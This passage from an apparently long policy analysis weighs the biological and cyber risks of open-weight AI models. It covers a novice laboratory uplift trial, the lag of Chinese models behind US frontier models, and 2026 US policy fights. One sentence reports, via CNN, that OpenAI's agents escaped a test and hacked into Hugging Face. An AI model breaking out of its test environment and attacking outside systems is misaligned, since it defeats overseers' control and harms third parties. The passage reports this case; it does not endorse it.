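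The same announcement included some evidence from real use. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development. One was preparing a grant application to study the chikungunya virus, and Anthropic found signs that the work was for a military research body. Anthropic called the cases "evidence of capability" but could not say that the scientists meant harm. The cases are weak evidence about amateurs, because the users already had scientific training. As with the state-linked hackers whom OpenAI disrupted, Anthropic could stop these users because they were working through its service.

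The 2026 finding on known weapons is stronger than the precautions of 2025 because Anthropic now says the model has the ability. But Anthropic is still judging its own model against a threshold it wrote and can rewrite. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' database tracking company policies, records such a change to the threshold for novel weapons. The earlier text was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new text requires a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification, but a model that greatly speeds up a competent team without replacing its best scientist might meet only the old description.

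In its review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR pointed out that the decision depends heavily on evaluations that require a lot of human work. Outsiders would find these evaluations hard to repeat. OpenAI is also testing what its models could add to expert research. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes two exploratory tests. In one, a model predicted the results of 21 unpublished experiments, and in the other it carried out laboratory work in simulation. Neither test shows whether a novice could grow a virus.

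In NTIA's example matrix, restricting models is an option in every row once an average person or a hobbyist can make the weapon with a model's help. Anthropic's CB-1 finding points towards that part of the matrix. But a model can give someone meaningful help without enabling them to finish the work, and testing novices in a laboratory is the way to find out how far they get.

### A laboratory trial with novices

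*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a stocked laboratory on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet, so the trial made the same comparison as NTIA's claim.

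The main result was the share of people who completed the three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless test virus). Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). This difference means little, since two more successes in the group with models would have reversed it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with models and 19 percent without. They estimated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial was therefore too small to rule out a sizeable effect.

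Other results suggest that the models may have helped somewhat. Of the people with models, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference that falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The people with models also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, a larger share of the group with models got that far.

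Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned before the trial, and estimated that a person with a model was about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a success rate about a quarter lower to one more than twice as high, including no effect. The researchers put the probability of a positive effect at 85.5 percent. That makes a modest benefit more likely than not, but an unplanned analysis deserves less weight than the planned one.

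The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells. They did worse at DNA assembly, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and 40 percent of those with models never uploaded a photograph. Participants may have got less out of the models than better-trained users would have, though those who used them more were not noticeably better at growing cells.

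The trial supports NTIA's argument that physical work is a serious obstacle. More than nine in ten participants failed to complete the core tasks, even though they were given a laboratory, equipment and materials. A real attacker would have to obtain all of these without attracting attention and combine the separate tasks into one project. The obstacle is not absolute, however, since five people completed the core tasks with only the internet to help them.

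The trial is much less informative about the models of late 2026. Most of its models were available in June 2025. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. Anthropic's firmest finding on known weapons came a year later and concerned a much newer model. The upper limit of 2.62 therefore applies only to the models in the trial and the way novices used them. Hong and colleagues cautioned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and noted that specialised biology tools released since make far fewer errors in sequence analysis. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to be public.

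### OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with Chinese models

Hong and colleagues used closed models, so their trial does not show how much a new open-weight model adds to those already public. OpenAI had to consider this before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's assessment.

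The researchers assumed that a skilled, well-funded attacker would modify the released model, so they tested the larger gpt-oss model both as released and in a version that OpenAI had made as capable in biology as it could. They compared it with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the strengthened gpt-oss did slightly better than o3 on one and worse on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, the strengthened model did about as well as o3 on average and scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model.

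It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but often by very little. It roughly matched Kimi K2 on practical knowledge that people seldom write down, was slightly better than DeepSeek's model on questions about laboratory protocols, and was clearly ahead on a troubleshooting test. The researchers found that, on most tests, another open model already scored about as well as the released version without web browsing. They concluded that gpt-oss posed "minimal marginal risk over existing open-weight models", and OpenAI took this into account when it decided to publish.

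OpenAI applied NTIA's comparison with already public weights to its own release, gpt-oss. Chinese models made gpt-oss look less dangerous because they had already given people most of the same abilities. If the US government had blocked gpt-oss, an amateur would have lost some help with troubleshooting but kept nearly everything else.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they had not strengthened the Chinese models in the same way, so they underestimated what those models could do at worst. Equal treatment would probably have narrowed the gap, which supports their conclusion. Their use of written tests is a more serious limitation, because the laboratory trial showed how poorly such tests can predict what a novice manages to do. OpenAI also had an interest in the result.

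The counterfactual argument was easiest to make while OpenAI considered both gpt-oss and the comparison models to be below High. It would not justify releasing the first open-weight model to cross that threshold, because people could not already download an equivalent. Once published, gpt-oss also became part of the baseline for the next release, so small increases in capability could add up, as they could under NTIA's test.

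OpenAI had also tried to make gpt-oss less knowledgeable by filtering hazardous material from its training data and reducing other biological data. The researchers compared it with o4-mini, a closed model without the same reduction, and found no clear loss of biological ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that filtering did work on specialised protein models, but that fine-tuning might undo it. Developers therefore can't yet count on filtering to make open release safe.

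### What the US government has published

The closest thing to a US government finding on this subject is CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), released on July 17, CAISI called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested.

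But CAISI measured "compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a model that confidently gives long, wrong answers would do as badly as one that gives correct ones. The results are useful for judging Z.ai's safeguards, but as CAISI noted, people can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. For someone prepared to do that, the model's usefulness depends on how much it knows, which the biology test did not measure.

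CAISI was more thorough about cyberattacks. On a test of building working attacks from known software flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent. There is no similar pair of figures for dangerous biology. The closest comparison is a set of difficult graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, on which GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent and Mythos Preview 92.9 percent. These questions are not about weapons, and scores this high can't separate the models well. Still, the contrast between the two tests is a good reason not to assume that a Chinese model far behind in cyber operations is equally far behind in biology.

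The US government appears to have published no measurement of how much an open-weight model, American or Chinese, could help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI may have unreleased results, and there is a good reason for secrecy, since a ranking of free models by their usefulness to a weapon-maker would help the weapon-maker choose. But without public results, Congress and outside researchers cannot check the premise on which the government leaves open weights unrestricted. Anthropic quotes a warning in the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment that advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats", but the quoted passage is about techniques such as genome editing, not open-weight models.

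Researchers outside government have gone further. In RAND's interview *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra said that her team had tested several open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, and that removing the safeguards was cheap and easy. Like NTIA in 2024, she stressed the physical obstacles, and called getting information out of a model "one small step" towards an attack. But if Guerra's team is right about capability, officials can no longer assume that only closed models provide the most worrying information. The interview doesn't name the models or give their scores, so it cannot show when open models caught up.

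### When the policymaking runway began

A company's classification of a closed model can mark the start of NTIA's policymaking runway, because it publicly notifies officials that the model may have a dangerous ability. If a precautionary classification is enough, the runway for help with known biological weapons began with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, or with ChatGPT agent in July. If a company must state definitively that a model has the ability, the runway began more than a year later. NTIA did not specify which should count.

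The runway ends when an open-weight model offers the same help. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, four months after treating GPT-5-thinking as High in biology. If GLM-5.2's biological ability matches its general ability, the runway lasted at most about thirteen months from Opus 4, or ten from GPT-5-thinking, and less if an earlier open model reached the same level. But if open models are weaker in biology than they are overall, the runway may not have ended yet, and officials can't tell without the missing biological tests.

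They had planned to use such a period to prepare, but the new federal rules on DNA screening do not take full effect until October 2027, almost two and a half years after Anthropic's first precaution. If GLM-5.2 was the model that ended that period, a ban on American open weights would not have extended it unless Z.ai had needed American weights to build the model.

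## How far Chinese open models trail, 2025 to 2026

When NTIA advised the government in 2024 to monitor open models, it reported no tests of Chinese ones. CAISI has published several such tests since September 2025. Where it matched a Chinese open model to an American closed one with a known release date, the Chinese model was four to eight months behind. But American open models have mostly been weaker than the best Chinese ones in 2026, so blocking the release of the American models would usually not have delayed rivals.

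### CAISI's evaluations

CAISI's first assessment, published on September 30, 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest DeepSeek model, on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described DeepSeek as "trailing far behind", but CAISI did not estimate the gap in months.

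Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025. In December CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though only a modest improvement on V3.1. CAISI tested cyber, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics, and again did not state the lag in months. Its results also compare Chinese open models with an American one, gpt-oss. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

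| Test | GPT-5 (US, closed) | gpt-oss (US, open) | DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 42.2 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 42.6 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge) | 87.7 | 77.7 | 81.9 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
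| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss on seven of the eight tests. Yet a month after its release, it had less than a twentieth as many Hugging Face downloads as gpt-oss had at the same point. A better Chinese model therefore doesn't automatically take users from an American one, though NTIA and the White House feared it might.

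CAISI first estimated a lag in months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, putting the model about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). It used nine benchmarks and added a fifth domain, abstract reasoning. V4 Pro almost matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in mathematics, scoring 97 percent against 100 on one test. It was far behind on a set of difficult hacking puzzles (32 percent against 71) and on PortBench (44 against 78), a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language.

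CAISI next tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It matched GPT-5.2 in overall ability, which put it about six months behind. CAISI judged its cyber ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out about four months earlier. GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro on PortBench.

Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on July 16, 2026, and planned to release the weights by July 27. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American institutes, appeared between those dates and covered only cyberattacks. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders.

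Kimi K3 also scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. It never ran code of its choice on the target, which the best American models did in about 20 of 41 cases. The institutes did not state the lag in months, and they based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on this one benchmark.

### How to calculate a lag

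To say that a model is eight months behind, evaluators score it on the same scale as older models and find the date when the leading models reached that score. CAISI calculates its scores using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates both each student's ability and each question's difficulty. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

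CAISI assumes that model *i*, with ability θᵢ, solves task *j*, with difficulty δⱼ, with probability

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales them so that a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a 460-point difference that gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of solving a given task (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so the lag in April 2026 was about eight months.

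CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of error of 28 points. Opus 4.6, which came out six months after GPT-5, scored about 200 points higher than V4 Pro. At that rate, 28 points equals a little less than a month of progress. The choice of tests can affect the estimated lag much more than this margin of error does.

The lag can also be estimated from the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR, a research organisation, measures task length by how long the work takes a skilled person. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data to estimate that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. It found that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they should be able to do tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. Task length for open models doubled every 3.9 months, so they would eventually catch up if both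 rates continued, though a few releases are weak evidence for such a forecast.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into its own index of capability. On that index, the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026). The institute's earlier estimate, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

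The UK government's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks, a lag of four to seven months. The institute's earlier internal tests had found a gap of six to ten months. DeepSeek V4 Pro also matched older closed systems, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. These figures cover only hacking and do not show how far the same models trail in other areas, such as biology.

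| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chinese and American models, overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Chinese and American models, overall | About 6 months, from release dates |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Chinese and American models, cyber | About 4 months, from release dates |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open and closed models, overall | 4 months on average |
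| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open and closed models, length of task | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Open and closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |

CAISI's figure for V4 Pro is twice Epoch's partly because it describes a single Chinese model, while Epoch's is an average for the best open models from any country. CAISI also gives each of its five domains equal weight. V4 Pro was nearly level with the frontier in mathematics but far behind in cyber and abstract reasoning, so an index that gave more weight to mathematics and less to cyber would have shown a smaller gap.

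DeepSeek's own results suggested a much shorter lag than CAISI's did. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, and some of the tests were not public. A developer can make its model look better by reporting only the tests that suit it. It can also train the model on the test questions, either deliberately or because they are widely available online, and the model then does worse on questions it wasn't trained on. CAISI did not say which of these explained the difference.

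GLM-5.2 shows a similar pattern. It scored 75 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, compared with 79 percent for Opus 4.6. On the private PortBench, it scored only 42 percent, compared with 60 percent for Opus 4.6. Z.ai had ranked the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Small choices in testing also affect scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and its ExploitBench score was 21.4 percent in one CAISI publication and 24 percent in the other.

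Distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, can also make estimates of the lag misleading. The trained model may learn to answer similar questions well without learning to carry out a long task in which each step depends on the last. It would look closer to the frontier on question-and-answer tests than in simulated attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak results on cyberattacks. That is plausible, but a developer that had spent less on training its model to hack would get the same pattern.

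The estimates also go out of date quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because American companies had released new models. The lag keeps growing until someone publishes a better open model, so a lag measured just after a Chinese release will be shorter than one measured just before it.

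### Comparing open models with each other

All these estimates measure how far open models trail closed ones, which officials need to know to estimate the time for policymaking that NTIA describes. To judge a ban on American open weights, they also have to compare the best American open model with the best Chinese one.

Chinese laboratories led among open-weight models for most of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. Moonshot extended that lead in the autumn with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it overtook both OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra and another Chinese model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, on Artificial Analysis's index. Moonshot put the model online in late October and published the weights on November 5, according to the Chinese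 technology site IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gave the model 55 points in October, which put it fourth among 215 models. A few weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported 47 points for it, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in between, which probably explains most of the drop. The October score of 55 is therefore not comparable with Claude's 65.

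The strongest American open models are newer and somewhat weaker than the best Chinese ones. Reflection, an American start-up, said that its model Beam compared favourably with GLM-5.2 on reasoning tests. According to The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America's Most Powerful Open-Weight AI*, this would make Beam better than any other American open model but slightly worse than the best from DeepSeek and Moonshot. Even if Reflection's claim is right, GLM-5.2 was already public when the company made it.

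*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open models trailed the closed frontier. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open model, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Kimi was therefore ahead of Ergo by 84 days of frontier progress.

The US and China are closer in small models that people can run at home. Tom's Hardware reported that Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 20 on Artificial Analysis's index, the same as Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B. But the Chinese model had already been available for several months.

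### How much time a ban would have bought

These dates and scores can be used to estimate what a ban on publishing American weights would have achieved, assuming the ban would not have changed when Chinese developers released their models.

If the government had blocked gpt-oss in August 2025, the ban would have bought no time in the abilities measured by the six tests in CAISI's table that were not about hacking, because DeepSeek's R1-0528 was already public and did better on them. On CVE-Bench, a test of attacking websites through known flaws, the ban would have bought at most three months, because Kimi K2 Thinking passed gpt-oss in November. On Cybench, a set of hacking competition puzzles, it might have bought longer, because none of the Chinese models in the table had caught up. CAISI did not test every Chinese model, and one of the others may have matched gpt-oss sooner.

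By the same calculation, restricting models in late 2026 would have gained less time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was public and ahead of Ergo on Raschka's measure, so blocking Ergo in December would not have delayed rivals in general ability. For the same reason, blocking Beam would have done little to delay them in the reasoning abilities that Reflection compared with GLM-5.2's. Either model may be unusually good at something dangerous, but the published scores do not show it.

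A ban on open weights would have gained the most time if an American company had wanted to publish its best model. OpenAI kept GPT-5 closed, so even without a ban, the public had to wait for a comparable Chinese release, which came eight months later by CAISI's measure.

| American model | Ability | Comparable Chinese open model | Time a ban would have bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Software, knowledge, science and mathematics | R1-0528, already public | None |
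| gpt-oss, August 2025 | CVE-Bench | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | At most 3 months |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Cybench | None in CAISI's December table | Perhaps more than 3 months |
| Ergo, December 2026 | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro, already public | None |
| GPT-5, August 2025, if OpenAI had wanted to publish it | Overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025, if OpenAI had wanted to publish it | Overall | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
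| Opus 4.6, February 2026, if Anthropic had wanted to publish it | Cyber | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 4 months |

The last three rows describe open releases that nobody proposed. The developers sell access to these models and had commercial reasons to keep the weights private, so a ban would not have made the public wait any longer. The figures would matter if a company decided to release the weights of a frontier model. Officials would then be considering a delay of roughly four to eight months, long enough to make the decision difficult.

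### Biology

Chinese models that match US models on general benchmarks may not match them in biology, and CAISI has published no measurement of what they could contribute to a biological weapon. V4 Pro was eight months behind overall, but it scored 74 percent on FrontierScience, a set of expert-level science problems, against 72 for Opus 4.6 and 79 for GPT-5.5. Chinese models may therefore be closer to the frontier in scientific knowledge than their overall lag suggests. In the results that IT之家 printed for Kimi K3.1 Pro, all six models scored between 78.9 and 81.9 percent on the biology test BioMysteryBench, with GPT-6 Astra lowest. Astra was well ahead on cyberattacks in the same table, so the biology test probably either doesn't separate strong models from weaker ones or measures something that the newest models have not improved at.

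A ban might therefore buy more or less time in biology than the overall scores suggest. It would be worth delaying an American open model that was weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro overall but much better at guiding laboratory work.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is too large to run on a home computer. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, so an amateur would have to rent a large server or use a company that hosts the model. For someone working alone, comparing small models such as Inkling 2 Mini and Qwen 3.8-27B may therefore be more relevant.

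### Whether a few months matter

Some people argue that even a short delay is valuable. AISI has warned, according to The Decoder, that the narrowing gap leaves cyber defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. If a closed model finds a serious software flaw, four months may be enough for the main companies to fix it before an open model can find it too. That is too short for slower work such as the federal rules on DNA screening, which will take about eleven months from publication to full effect, longer than any of the lags above.

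A standing ban would also delay each new ability, so defenders could count on a similar warning period every time. This is the strongest argument for restricting weights that these numbers support, but it depends on American developers otherwise publishing models at or near the frontier. In 2026, most of the warning period came from their decision to keep those models closed, and a Chinese release ended it.

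The US lead also matters in the debate over slowing AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large the lead would have to be and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks the reluctance to slow down comes more from anxiety about China than from the benchmarks, which have consistently shown the United States ahead. Because a company could slow its research and still publish its weights, or keep its weights private and work as fast as it can, a lead large enough for one of these decisions may be irrelevant to the other.

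### Chinese dependence on American technology

These estimates of time bought would be too low if Chinese developers needed American help that a ban could take away.

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* argues that Chinese AI developers need American help. It puts their models about six and a half months behind American ones, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI, and attributes much of their progress to American technology. The Korea Times reported that in September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract abilities from advanced American models.

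Chinese companies buy or rent chips and distil closed models through online services, and neither requires open American weights. Tom's Hardware suggested that tighter limits on both could widen the gap to nine months, and cited a Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed releases for lack of chips. The nine-month figure is a projection without a stated source, so it is weak evidence, but it is plausible that tighter limits would slow Chinese releases. If they did, a ban on publishing a frontier American model would also buy more time, because the Chinese substitute would arrive later.

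Chinese developers learned from Llama when American open models were better than their own, but they have less to gain from American weights now that the best open models are Chinese. Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own Kimi K3, which it would still have had if Ergo or Beam had been withheld.

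## The 2026 disputes over testing and restricting open models

In 2026 the Trump administration began asking American companies to submit their most capable models for testing before release, but officials reportedly left out open-weight models. They also considered restricting Chinese open models, which American companies were adopting because they were cheap and worked well enough. Most of the proposed restrictions would affect only what Americans do with models that are already public. Controls on chips and distillation might delay the next Chinese model. In October the Chinese government proposed rules that would let it hold back some models itself.

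### The June order and the shutdown of two closed models

Officials took more interest in testing after Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April, warning that it was good at finding software flaws. In June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary review programme. The order lets the government access certain models in the 30 days before release, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of American reports by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

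The Commerce Department acted more forcefully the same month. On June 12 it told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. They stayed off for 18 days, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, and Commerce later removed the controls.

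Commerce could not have done this to an open-weight model, because the developer would have had nothing to switch off.

The R Street Institute, which opposes restrictions on open models, argued that the shutdown helped Chinese developers and showed foreign customers that Washington had a kill switch. Lawfare reported that the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". A foreign company that fears another shutdown has good reason to prefer weights it can keep, and the best such weights in 2026 were usually Chinese.

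### Kimi K3 and the threat of restrictions

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. Within a day it had replaced Fable 5 at the top of a popular ranking for programming web interfaces, a first for a Chinese model, according to The Wire China (2026). It did much worse in cyberattack tests, but its release made investors doubt how long the American lead would last.

That month Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips and improperly distilling American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) predicted that some Chinese technology companies would almost certainly be added to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export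 blacklist.

The White House favoured banning particular Chinese models over banning all of them, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. A selective ban would spare harmless models, but officials would have to decide what counts as the same model. The American company Anysphere built Composer 2, the model in its Cursor programming tool, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A ban on Kimi K2.5 would either cover Composer 2, an American product, or exempt models built on Kimi K2.5 and be easy to evade.

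### The industry letter

American companies responded on July 24 with a joint letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Palantir, Hugging Face and Reflection. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

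The signatories argued that open weights let small companies build on advanced models cheaply, keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They acknowledged that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they thought defenders needed models as capable as the attackers' and that many independent researchers would find more flaws than a few closed companies. They asked the government for computing power and shared training resources, and warned that "premature restrictions" could drive innovation overseas.

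Their argument about defenders has at least one good example. According to CNN's *Open vs. closed*, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked into Hugging Face, Hugging Face said it had to use a Chinese open-weight model to investigate and defend itself because the guardrails on closed models got in the way. Hugging Face would have been worse off if a government had made such models hard to get. The example applies much less to biology, where defence is slower.

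The signatories' warning about innovation moving overseas resembles NTIA's in 2024. Like NTIA, they did not estimate how long a restriction would delay anyone. They also did not estimate how soon a foreign developer would replace a restricted American model.

Many signatories also had commercial reasons to sign. Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models than if a handful of developers serve everyone, and it publishes the open Nemotron models. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, and Google also develops the open Gemma models. Meta publishes an open model, Muse Glimmer, and depends on advertising rather than model sales. The Decoder observed that many of the letter's supporters also wanted to weaken OpenAI and Anthropic in the market.

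OpenAI's signature is harder to explain, since it mostly sells closed models. It has published gpt-oss, so it has some interest in keeping open release legal. But the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, whose low prices hurt both companies. If the report is right, OpenAI may want to be free to publish its own weights while facing less competition from Chinese models. The letter it signed, however, opposes restrictions on open models and makes no exception for Chinese ones.

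Advocates outside the industry put more weight on foreign users. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warned that domestic rules penalising open models would hand global leadership in them to other countries. For a similar reason, Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, called for making safer American open models a national priority. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* called restrictions the greater danger at present because they would harm innovation and liberty, but accepted that concerns about Chinese models in some infrastructure might be valid.

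### Anthropic's objections

Dario Amodei published Anthropic's position on July 27. He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. That danger does not depend on whether the weights are public. The worst model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

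He also worried that open weights could make cyberattacks and biological attacks more likely. But he argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He is right about misuse, though a ban on business use might still protect a company from a hidden backdoor or from dependence on a Chinese supplier.

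Amodei wanted tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon "with widely available materials", while a defence would take years.

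That fear conflicts with NTIA's view that materials and laboratory work are serious obstacles, which the 2025 trial with novices supported. But the trial used models a year older than those Amodei was writing about, and he presented the danger as something to test for before release.

Mandatory testing would probably burden Anthropic less than it would many competitors, because Anthropic already runs extensive tests and does not publish its weights. An open developer might be unable to release a model that failed. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, which partly answers the complaint that he wants rules only large companies can afford. The reported lobbying against Chinese models is difficult to judge. Anthropic may have asked privately for something Amodei disowned in public, or it may only have pressed for the measures on chips and distillation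 that he openly supports.

He conceded that effective testing would have to be global and include China. Testing only in the United States would have the same weakness as a US-only ban.

### The exemption of August 4

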